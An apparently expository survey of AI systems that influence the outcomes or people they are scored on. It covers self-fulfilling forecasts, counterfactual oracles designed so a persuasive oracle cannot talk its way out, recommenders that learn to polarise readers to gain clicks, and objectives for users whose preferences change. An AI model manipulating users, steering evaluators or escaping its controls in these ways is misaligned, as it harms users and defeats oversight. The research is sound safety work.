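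This suggests choosing a rule for which $G'/G''$ is small everywhere. If $G(p)$ is proportional to $e^{Kp}$, the ratio is always $1/K$. With $K = 50$, the newspaper's best forecast is 62 percent and the true probability is 61 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for two outcomes, such rules can make the error as small as the designer likes if the forecaster's influence has a known limit.

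The drawback is that the stakes become extremely uneven. With $K = 50$, the rule penalizes the same small misreport about 4,000 times as heavily when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. An AI system trained with such a rule might learn very little about events with probabilities near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any rule with the same guarantee, the stakes become exponentially more uneven as the permitted error shrinks.

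With three or more outcomes, even this remedy is unavailable. For any given limit on a forecast's influence on the outcome, no proper scoring rule can guarantee that the best-scoring forecast's error stays below a certain level. When influence is small, this level grows at least in proportion to it. In simulations of 948 random linear reactions to forecasts, with five possible outcomes and squared-error scoring, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. The problem is therefore not confined to contrived cases, but because the reactions were invented, this average does not measure how large the problem is in practice.

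Another approach is to retrain the forecaster on the latest true probability, as the lender did with its model. Its forecasts then move from 0 to 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on towards the stable value of 0.6. In the example with three correct forecasts, a newspaper that started at 50 percent would drift down to 10 percent, while one that started at 70 percent would drift up to 90 percent. An arbitrary starting forecast may therefore determine whether the bank survives, even though the forecaster is not choosing between these results to improve its score.

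### An oracle whose scored answers go unread

An *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that an oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it. The paper's *counterfactual oracle* has no reason to give that answer, because it is rewarded only for answers nobody reads.

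After the oracle has written its answer, a random device occasionally triggers an *erasure*. An automated system then hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and scores the oracle with a proper rule. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Its reward is

$$R = I_E\, S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the quantity it has to predict, $o$ is its answer and $S$ is the scoring rule. The oracle does best by reporting the expected value of $F$ given an erasure. It is much like the agent that had to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope if nobody had turned it on. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a diagram in which the actual state of the world has no effect on the oracle's reward, which removes the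 incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies.

The drawback is that the oracle learns only from erasures. If 1 percent of answers are erased, it needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. People also have to manage without each erased answer. They can't ask a second oracle instead, because the first oracle would then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Some questions require further work after an erasure. If the question is whether a medical treatment will succeed, someone must still try the treatment so that the automated system can score the answer.

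Even a perfectly trained oracle can give answers that become wrong once people read them. Suppose publishing nothing has the same effect on depositors as publishing a forecast of 0 percent. The oracle then reports a 30 percent chance of a bank run, but publishing that answer raises the chance to 45 percent.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the problem by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast was erased before anyone saw it, profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people saw the forecast, a company's profit was 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but the network's training did not reward it for finding that number. Its squared error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on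 published ones. Even if it predicted the erased cases perfectly, its average squared error on published forecasts would be about 19. The researchers plotted the error against the number of erasures rather than the number of questions, so their chart does not show how many questions the training would take in practice.

These answers are still useful to a reader who wants to know what will happen if no one is warned. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks generally hope the answer will help prevent them. The paper also proposes an oracle whose answers are erased only in its planning model. People could then read every real answer, but the oracle would have to rely on that model to work out what would have happened if they hadn't.

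Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can choose only from a short list of safe answers. It therefore can't write a long, manipulative message, but people read the answers it is scored on, so it could still cause a bank run by forecasting one. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend it for questions where publishing an answer does not change which answer is best.

### Forecasts for each possible response

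People often want to know what will happen if they act on a forecast, but the counterfactual oracle does not tell them. A *conditional forecast* gives a separate probability of the outcome for each action they might take. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few cases with it. If the forecast affects the outcome only through people's choice of action, publishing it does not change these conditional probabilities.

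The forecaster can still influence which action people choose. Suppose that a central bank can rescue a troubled bank with a loan, which works 50 percent of the time, or a merger, which works 25 percent of the time. If the forecaster is honest, the central bank chooses the loan and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that the loan works only 20 percent of the time, the central bank chooses the merger. The forecast for the merger is correct, the expected error falls to 0.19, and nobody tests the false claim about the loan. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule prevents this kind of manipulation for every way people might respond to forecasts.

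Hudson solves this by having two forecasters compete, scoring each on its own accuracy minus its rival's. The central bank believes the more favourable forecast for each action. If one forecaster lies about the loan and the other is honest, the central bank still chooses the loan, and the liar loses by 0.09. If both lie, either can gain 0.09 by telling the truth. Steering the central bank towards the merger makes forecasting easier for both, so neither gains an advantage. Hudson proves that the central bank gets an honest forecast for the best action and chooses it, assuming both forecasters know the true probabilities and respond optimally to each other.

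In a toy environment, models that Hudson trained with this competitive score did not learn to manipulate the choice. Competitive training also removed manipulation that models had already learned, faster and more thoroughly than removing the incentive to manipulate did. In an earlier proposal, the decision-maker occasionally chooses actions at random, so that any false claim might be tested. But people may be unwilling to take a bad action just to check a forecast, and if random choices are rarer, training needs more data, as with the oracle's erasures.

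Boeken and colleagues suggest removing the reward for predictability from the score itself. If several comparable banks receive the same forecast $p$, and a fraction $\hat{p}$ of the $n$ banks suffer a run, the forecaster's charge is

$$(\hat{p} - p)^2 - \frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n-1}.$$

The second term corrects for chance variation, so on average the charge equals the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. In the original bank example, the expected charge is now 0.04 for a forecast of 1.0 and 0 for the correct forecast of 0.6. The method needs at least two comparable outcomes, so it can't score a forecast about a single bank. If several forecasts would be correct, they all have the same expected charge, so the forecaster has no incentive to cause a run or to prevent one.

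## A recommender that changes what its users click on

A recommender system, the software that picks which videos, posts or products a person sees, can change that person's tastes. Its objective signal is usually engagement, such as clicks, likes or viewing time, which depends on those tastes. If a month of recommendations makes someone keener on football, football videos get more clicks, and the system appears to have become better at its job.

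### The exposure loop and the preference loop

Suppose a system chooses between two videos, each of which one viewer in ten would click on. From a few early showings, it estimates their click rates at 0.12 and 0.08, so it shows the first. Over the next thousand showings, about a hundred people click, and the estimate falls to roughly 0.10. That is still above 0.08, so the system never shows the second video and never corrects its low estimate. This is the *exposure loop*, in which the system gets click data only on what it shows. A lender that never finds out whether rejected applicants would have repaid has the same problem.

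In the *preference loop*, the videos the system shows change what people like. Suppose showing the first video regularly raises its click rate to 0.15, while the second video's rate stays at 0.10. Ranking the first video higher is now correct, but only because of the system's own earlier choices.

The two loops need different fixes. In the exposure loop, viewers would still respond equally to both videos if they saw them, so the evaluator is unchanged. The system only lacks information, and showing the second video to a few viewers at random would soon correct the estimate of 0.08. In the preference loop, the viewers themselves have changed, so the same test would only confirm that the gap is real.

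The exposure loop can also make users with different tastes look alike in the recommender's estimates. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes a toy film recommender that acts on its own estimates. It wrongly estimates that two users have the same tastes, so it recommends the same films to both. A recommender that chose films at random did not produce this error.

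### When interests run away

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, analysed the two loops separately. In their model, a number $\mu_t(a)$ describes a user's interest in item $a$ at time $t$. In their simulations, the probability of a click is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu_t(a)}},$$

and interest changes by a small step $\delta(a)$ after a click and by the same amount in the opposite direction if the user sees the item and doesn't click.

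Let the step be 0.01. A user whose interest is 1 clicks 73 percent of the time, so each showing raises interest by an average of $0.01 \times (0.73 - 0.27) = 0.0046$. A user whose interest is −1 clicks 27 percent of the time, so each showing lowers interest by the same average amount. Repeated showings therefore tend to strengthen the user's initial leaning, and the average change per showing gets larger as the leaning grows.

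Jiang and colleagues call an interest *strongly degenerate* if its distance from the starting point grows without limit, which matches the usual idea of a runaway loop. They prove that an interest is strongly degenerate if each step has a maximum size and the interest, once extreme, keeps drifting outwards at some minimum average rate. *Weak degeneracy* isn't a runaway loop in the usual sense, because it requires only that the distance eventually exceeds any given limit, even if it shrinks again afterwards. Its conditions are very mild and even cover a user whose interest usually returns to the middle, because chance will eventually carry it arbitrarily far.

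These theorems describe an item that the user sees repeatedly, so the recommender affects the user's interests through how often it shows each item. Jiang and colleagues compared five ways of choosing 5 items out of 100 at each of 5,000 steps. Interests moved fastest under a system that was given every item's $\delta$ and showed the items with the largest values. Next came a system that was given the user's current interests and showed the items the user liked most, then two standard methods for balancing new items against proven ones, and finally random selection. Under every method except random selection, recommendations soon narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew most with clicks.

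The system that pushed users' interests to extremes fastest also earned the most clicks in the long run, so rewarding total clicks over the whole period would also reward that shift. But the system that showed only current favourites pushed interests to extremes too, even though it did not choose items for their effect on later tastes.

Adding a little randomness to the choice of favourites made interests run away faster, because it led the system to items that reinforced themselves more strongly. Only larger amounts slowed the process. A steady supply of new items worked better for the methods without perfect knowledge, because it limited how often the user saw any one item.

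All of this assumes that interest reinforces itself. Jiang and colleagues also consider a simpler rule, $\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\mu_t + b$. If $k$ is positive, interest generally grows exponentially, but if $k$ is between −2 and 0, it settles at $-b/k$ no matter how often the item appears. Real tastes may follow either pattern, and a platform cannot observe them directly.

### An outer loop that selects for changed users

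In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied whether a learner that is meant to ignore the future might start changing its users anyway. A recommender can improve its predictions by steering people, but one trained only on the current click isn't rewarded for making next week's users more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* when a behaviour would improve performance but training doesn't lead the learner to adopt it.

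An outer training loop can reveal the incentive. The researchers used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Even if each learner is short-sighted, this selection can favour behaviour that improves later performance.

One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. If $C_t$ is 1 when it cooperates at step $t$ and 0 when it defects, its reward is

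$$R_t = C_{t-1} - \tfrac{1}{2}C_t - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Cooperating loses half a point now and adds a full point at the next step. Cooperation counts as a failure here because it represents giving up a little accuracy now to get a more convenient user later. Ordinary learners that counted only the current reward almost always defected, as intended. But a learner that cooperates with probability $p$ earns an average of $(p-1)/2$ per step, so cooperators do better when the outer loop compares learners. Population-based training with large populations often produced cooperation, and did so more often when selection was more frequent.

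A learner can also fail the test without an outer loop. In three of five runs, a Q-learner that counted only immediate reward cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it tended to be cooperating when it received the bonus from earlier cooperation, and it credited that bonus to its current move.

The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates still loses the half point, but the next learner to arrive gets the full point. Context swapping brought behaviour close to normal in this test and in a prediction task where a deliberately wrong forecast made later outcomes easier to predict. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

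Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news recommender, a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. Showing an article always increased the user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. In 20 runs with 20 learners each, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user had typically become dominant.

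A more accurate recommender might change its users more just because it shows them what they like, so the researchers also compared learners at equal accuracy. Population-based training produced larger changes than ordinary training above 60 percent accuracy, but smaller ones at low accuracy. The researchers built the simulation so that users changed under both methods, so the result concerns only how much the outer loop added. Context swapping did not work well in the recommender, although it had worked in the simpler tests.

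### Learning to polarise a reader

Reinforcement learning with a long horizon can reward changes in users without an outer loop, because its objective already includes later clicks. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a Q-learning agent to make 30 recommendations in a row to one of five simulated users. It could recommend a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source. The most left-wing user initially clicked on 40 percent of left-wing articles and 10 percent of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, with the probability capped at 75 percent.

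Recommending only left-wing articles to this user would get about 12 clicks if the click rate stayed at 40 percent. Suppose instead that ten right-wing articles were enough to raise the user's click rate on left-wing articles to its maximum. The right-wing articles would get about 1 click and the next twenty left-wing articles would get 15, so provoking the user would produce more clicks, 16 in total.

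The agent learned a strategy of this kind. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session finding out which way they leaned, most of the second quarter recommending right-wing articles, and the second half recommending mainly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users and left alone the centrist, whom it could not polarise. It also used the strategy on users who had not appeared in training.

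A crude alternative policy earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training still converged on polarising users, even though a policy not designed to polarise them did about as well. The result also suggests that preventing the behaviour might not reduce engagement much, at least among users whom the researchers had designed to be easy to polarise.

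Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish user tampering from tampering with a reward function because the rule that turns a click into a point never changes. They treat the user as part of the environment. But if the evaluator includes the user, who decides whether to click, the agent has still changed the evaluator.

Several of the designs that worked for the agent with rocks and diamonds assume that the quantity it might tamper with carries no information about how the world will behave. A user's tastes break this assumption because they determine the next click. Scoring recommendations with a fixed model of the user's current tastes doesn't require the assumption, but the system would then be slow to detect that someone had become interested in politics for reasons unrelated to its recommendations.

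### Putting a price on changed preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to estimate, before a recommender is deployed, how it would change its users' preferences. They train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to predict how preferences would develop under a different recommender. The method has to assume how preferences produce choices, because the records don't show preferences directly.

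They then compare the predicted preferences with two reference points. One is what the user liked at the start. The other is what the user would have come to like if the recommendations had been random, which they call *natural preference shifts*. The new objective adds three measures of engagement:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi}) + \hat r_t(u_0) + \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\right].$$

Each term scores the items the user chooses under recommender $\pi$. The first uses the preferences that $\pi$ has produced, the second the initial preferences, and the third the natural ones. A recommender that changes people so that they enjoy its recommendations does well on the first term but may do badly on the others.

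Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who started with similar tastes. The simulation made users' choices more predictable in two other regions of taste, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting users' tastes toward those regions. The scores below are for recommenders trained directly on these users.

| Recommender | Engagement by current tastes | By initial tastes | By natural tastes |
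|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the system with a long horizon got the most engagement, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial tastes. The short-sighted system also shifted users' tastes, though less. The penalty kept users much closer to both reference points. It reduced engagement by about 30 percent for the system with a long horizon, though Carroll and colleagues call the loss in engagement slight.

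Systems trained on the two extra measures would be expected to do better on them, so a harder test was whether the learned model could replace the users during training. Judged by the users' true preferences, a system trained on the model had a combined score of 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The model ranked the systems correctly, but it overestimated the combined score of the unpenalised system trained on the users themselves, giving 8.91 instead of the true 6.33.

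The penalty discourages any departure from the reference points, even one the user would welcome, such as discovering opera. It therefore does not settle which of a person's changing preferences should count.

Users might also protect themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who click less often whenever their opinions have moved too far from where they began. If the recommendations and their friends' opinions are far enough from their original view, their probability of clicking falls to zero and the recommender loses its direct influence, though it can still influence them through friends who keep clicking. This result is theoretical and relies on people noticing how far their own opinions have moved.

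### What moved on real platforms

Evidence based on real behaviour is less uniform. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, used the Amazon purchase histories of 2,191 people to simulate shoppers and a recommender that is regularly retrained on their purchases. Individual simulated shoppers bought a wider variety of products, but overall demand became concentrated on fewer products.

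The group qualified this finding in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), which also simulates music listening. At the end of a simulation, people who relied more on recommendations could have more varied habits than those who relied on them less. But when the researchers held reliance fixed and followed people over time, individual variety fell under every recommender they tested. Both studies start from real records but use an assumed rule to generate later choices. They can show changes in what people buy or play, but not in opinions or satisfaction.

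A field experiment shows how a live recommender can respond to new information about its users. One of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record videos reminding viewers to go to sleep. For about a week in 2022, it raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. Each user's boost ended once a reminder appeared in their feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second received a reminder.

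The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent. Late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher eight weeks after the campaign, while the increase in total use faded after about six weeks.

Luo and colleagues explain this through the exposure loop. The system had rarely shown some users celebrity videos, so it had little evidence that those users would like them. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the system then changed what it recommended. Feeds did change after the boost ended, and categories that celebrity fans already tended to watch gained the most. But the shifts were small, with the share of gaming videos rising by about 0.15 percentage points over the following eight weeks and that of celebrity entertainment by about 0.01. People also played a larger fraction of what the system showed them in almost every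 category, which could reflect better recommendations or a change in the viewers. The study mainly measured usage and the content of feeds, so it does not establish whether people were glad of the extra viewing.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site that imitated YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on the study's measures of users' attitudes. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average (University of Pennsylvania, *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*), which leaves little time for a preference loop to develop. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) also cautioned in an earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, that academic experiments can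 detect only effects above a certain size.

The algorithmic feed on X, formerly Twitter, changed some of its users' political opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Nature Asia reports 4,965 participants. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement. It also made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, according to figures quoted in the blog post *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

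Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effects. Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identity may take longer to change than opinions on current issues.

Gauthier and colleagues traced the different effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off partly to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed more conservative content and fewer posts from traditional media, and it led people to follow conservative activists. They kept following those accounts after the algorithm was off, so its influence on what they saw could continue. An experiment that only switches the algorithm off may therefore find no effect because the algorithm has already changed which accounts people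 follow.

Surveys of individuals could also miss changes in who interacts with whom. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that a chronological feed made political debate less segregated overall, though in a model rather than an experiment on users.

The main findings of these field experiments are about platform use, attitudes and feed content, not users' stated satisfaction. More time on a platform is therefore weak evidence that its recommendations have become better for its users.

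### Reward or side effect

None of the field experiments shows that training rewarded a platform's recommender for changing its users. In the YouTube experiments, researchers chose the slant of the recommendations, so the results don't show what a platform's training would favour. On X, the algorithm may have promoted activists' posts because they got an immediate response, and changed users' opinions only as a side effect. An algorithm rewarded in training for changing those opinions could also have produced the same results.

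The short-video platform's ranking score combines predictions of how long a person will watch a video and whether they will like or share it. Each prediction covers a single video, so the score doesn't reward developing a taste that increases engagement later. But the platform weights the predictions according to its business goals. If its engineers chose the weights through live trials lasting several weeks, those trials could favour weights that change users, just as a lender's trials could.

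Carroll and colleagues cite work at YouTube and Meta on recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, so some platforms may create the incentive more directly. A system with this incentive may not act on it. Kasirzadeh and Evans define exploitation of user tampering by comparing a system's recommendations with those the same training would have produced if recommendations could not affect users' preferences. Researchers can make that comparison in a simulation by switching the effect off. On a live platform, they would need access to the training process and a model of users accurate enough to remove the effect of past recommendations.

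## An assistant whose user comes to want something else

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order a burger. It is unclear whether the assistant should follow her old instruction or her new one. If training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, its best policy might be to soothe her worries about her health until she is happy to eat burgers every day. Alice would then be truly satisfied, but the Alice who gave the original instruction might be horrified.

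Penalizing recommender systems for shifting users' preferences does not settle which of a person's changing preferences should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, is the source of the Alice example. It compares several answers and finds problems with all of them.

### Scores that change with the person

Their framework is the *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP. It has states $s$ and actions $a$, like any reinforcement learning problem, but it also has a set $\Theta$ of *cognitive states* that the person might be in. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. An action can change the world, the person or both, with probabilities

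$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

A person's cognitive state includes anything that affects how they would rate an outcome, such as beliefs, moods and preferences, because current methods of learning rewards from people don't separate these.

The reward function of the agent with the rocks and diamonds could also change, but the agent's designers could compare it with the function they intended. A DR-MDP has no such standard. Carroll, Foote and colleagues doubt that a person has a single true reward function, or that anyone could recover it from biased and inconsistent feedback if it existed. They call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

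They define influence by comparison with an *inaction policy*, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the system does nothing. If $\xi^\theta$ is the sequence of cognitive states that the person goes through, a policy $\pi$ influences the person when

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

An incentive for influence, as used so far, includes side effects, which an instrumental control incentive leaves out. Suppose an objective rewarded an assistant only for acting at random. Changing the user would not raise the assistant's score, but if its random actions happened to change the user, the objective would still create an incentive for influence.

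### When converting Bob pays

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him some, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which returns him to his old self. He scores the system's actions as follows.

| | System leaves him alone | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob before conversion | 10 | −100 |
| Bob after conversion | −100 | 100 |

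The unconverted Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even at times when he would enjoy them, while the converted Bob wants it always to show them. No policy is best for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

One option is to let Bob score each step as the person he is at that step. The system then maximises the *real-time reward*, $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning do roughly this, because each click reflects what the user likes at that moment. Leaving Bob alone for $H$ steps earns $10H$. Converting him immediately and keeping him converted earns

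$$-100 + 100(H-1).$$

Conversion is better when $90H > 200$, so it pays from three steps onwards. The three-step totals depend heavily on which Bob does the scoring:

| Who scores every step | Leave Bob alone | Convert him and keep him converted |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at that step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

If Bob scores everything at the end, the system gains by converting him even when there is only one step, because the converted Bob gives his own conversion 100 points. If he scores everything by his original preferences, the system does not convert him, no matter how many steps there are.

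The claim that Bob gains more from his conversion than he loses, which someone might use to defend real-time reward, assumes that 100 points means the same to both Bobs. Comparing their scores this way also gives each Bob a reason to exaggerate. If the unconverted Bob changed his −100 to −1,000, conversion would no longer be worthwhile over ten steps. But the converted Bob could then raise his own score to 1,000, and the two could keep exaggerating indefinitely.

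A system that maximizes real-time reward can even act against a preference that the person holds both before and after being influenced. Suppose a person initially scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, they are easier to please and score being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. They prefer being left alone in both cases. But leaving them alone for all three steps earns only $5 + 5 + 5 = 15$, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns $0 + 20 + 25 = 45$.

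Carroll, Foote and colleagues give exactly the same numbers to Bob's case and to that of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she is energised, she wishes it would always nudge her. Many people would trust the energised Diana more than the tired one, and the unconverted Bob more than the converted one. A rule that uses only these numbers has to treat the two cases alike, so something else has to determine which self to trust.

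### A poet who dislikes poetry

Scoring plans with the current reward function removed the first agent's reason to step on the tiles that changed its parameters. With a human user, the equivalent is to learn their preferences once and keep using them, which gives the *initial reward*, $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. This protects Bob if the designers learn his preferences before his conversion. If they learn them afterwards, the system will keep him converted, and if he recovers, it will convert him again. Regular retraining may not help, because the converted Bob would ask for more of the same.

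A cooking game illustrates this *lock-in*. A robot helps a human player who at first enjoys only delivering finished soups, but who learns to like putting onions in the pot by doing it. If the robot maximises the player's initial reward, it has a reason to stop the player from ever adding an onion. If it maximises real-time reward, it has a reason to block the plates until the player gives up on delivering soups and learns to like adding onions. Each soup takes three onions, so a player who likes adding them has more to enjoy.

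Maximizing initial reward can also lead a system to change the preferences it is meant to preserve. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, a user named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and scores each step of it at −10. By Derek's initial preferences, the best policy is to turn him into a poet and keep encouraging him forever, even though the total after 100 steps is −1,000 by his preferences as a poet.

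This objective doesn't reward changing Derek's preferences directly. They change because living the life he wanted makes him stop wanting it. Similar examples can make the person's later experience arbitrarily bad. An assistant maximizing real-time reward would leave Derek alone, since his unhappiness would lower its reward, but it would convert Bob.

### Three effects of the horizon

Earlier papers disagreed about whether a short horizon makes influence less likely. Krueger and colleagues favoured keeping horizons short, while others described harmful influence within a single step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues explain the disagreement by distinguishing three effects.

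A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's mind takes ten steps, a system trained on five-step interactions can never do it during training.

A longer horizon also gives the system more time to benefit from influencing the person, as it did with Bob. The paper proves this for a simple class of problems, in which the person has two possible reward functions, nothing is random and the change is permanent. Suppose the best policy without influence earns an average of $r_0$ per step in the long run, and some policy earns $r_1$ per step after the change. If $r_1 > r_0$, every policy that maximises real-time reward will change the person once the horizon is long enough, because making the change loses a fixed amount of reward while the benefit keeps growing. If the change loses 1,000 points and raises the average from 10 to 11, the gain makes up for the loss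 after about 1,000 steps. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he recovers when the system leaves him alone. It also applies to welcome changes, such as learning to enjoy the piano.

Finally, a system with a short horizon can miss the later harm of influencing its user. Suppose a reader gives an ordinary news story 5 points and a clickbait headline 8, but clickbait destroys the reader's trust, so the reader gives everything afterwards 1. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait for the extra 3 points. Over ten steps it earns 17, while ordinary news would have earned 50. A system that looks two steps ahead predicts the drop and chooses news. It may plan to use clickbait on the next step, but if it replans at every step, it keeps putting this off. But if it knows that the session will end after ten steps, its best plan is to finish with clickbait.

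YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a recommender that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait may also be able to learn that addictive habits increase viewing.

Influence can also be better than inaction at intermediate horizons only. In another of the paper's examples, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing them loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, dropping by a point each step. With a horizon of 5 steps, influence earns 4 points in total and inaction earns 5. Influence is better for horizons from 6 to 15, but at 16 inaction is ahead again, by 16 points to 15.

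It can be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video separately, but it based each choice on how long it predicted the user would keep watching in that session. If engineers repeatedly retrain such a system on the behaviour of its latest version, and its predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the policy that reinforcement learning would have found for the whole session. Its effective horizon is then the period that the metric covers.

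### Eight answers to whose evaluation counts

No horizon removes every incentive for influence, so the paper compares eight versions of the objective. The examples in the table are Bob, Derek and the clickbait reader.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Influence it can still reward | When it leads to doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Converting Bob | When changing the person doesn't pay, as with Derek |
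| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Converting Bob, even within one step | Seldom, because the system can choose its judge |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Making Derek a poet, or keeping a converted Bob converted | When the initial self objects to every action, as the unconverted Bob does |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Making Derek a poet, or serving clickbait | When those selves object to every action, as with Bob |
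| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | None | When every useful action changes the person, as in most of the paper's examples |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Serving clickbait, or making Derek a poet | When the present self prefers it, as the unconverted Bob does |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designers choose | Whatever that self favours, including changes to the person | When the chosen self prefers it |
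| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Only changes that no self rates below inaction | When some self objects to every action, as with Bob and Derek |

Final reward gives a system the most freedom to influence people. With Derek, the best plan is to keep him writing until the last step and then let him stop, so that he admires poets again by the time he judges. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers resembles this objective, because the answer can affect the person before they rate it.

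Natural shifts reward is one of the terms added to the objective in the recommender experiments. It allows for changes that people would go through anyway, but it provides no incentive to help them develop better than they would have alone. Privileged reward works well if it uses the right self's preferences, so the designers still have to decide which self that is. They might choose an ideal self who is fully informed and calm, but they can't collect ratings from such a person.

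The "UD" in ParetoUD stands for *unambiguously desirable*. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the total reward that the self $\theta$ expects from a policy. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

ParetoUD requires that none of the person's selves think the person would have been better off without the system. It also requires that no other policy meeting this condition be better for one self without being worse for another.

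This still allows a system to help someone change. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an assistant could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would come to favour whichever career they took up, but every possible Taylor thinks that staying stuck is worst, so either kind of persuasion is unambiguously desirable.

The criterion is extremely cautious. Doing nothing always meets it, and for Bob, Derek and Diana, no other policy does, so Diana's trainer would never speak to her. Every self that the system could produce has a veto, even if that self never exists. Suppose the unconverted Bob would like the system to recommend a fact-checking site, but the converted Bob would hate this even more than being left alone. The criterion then forbids the recommendation.

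### Which influence is legitimate

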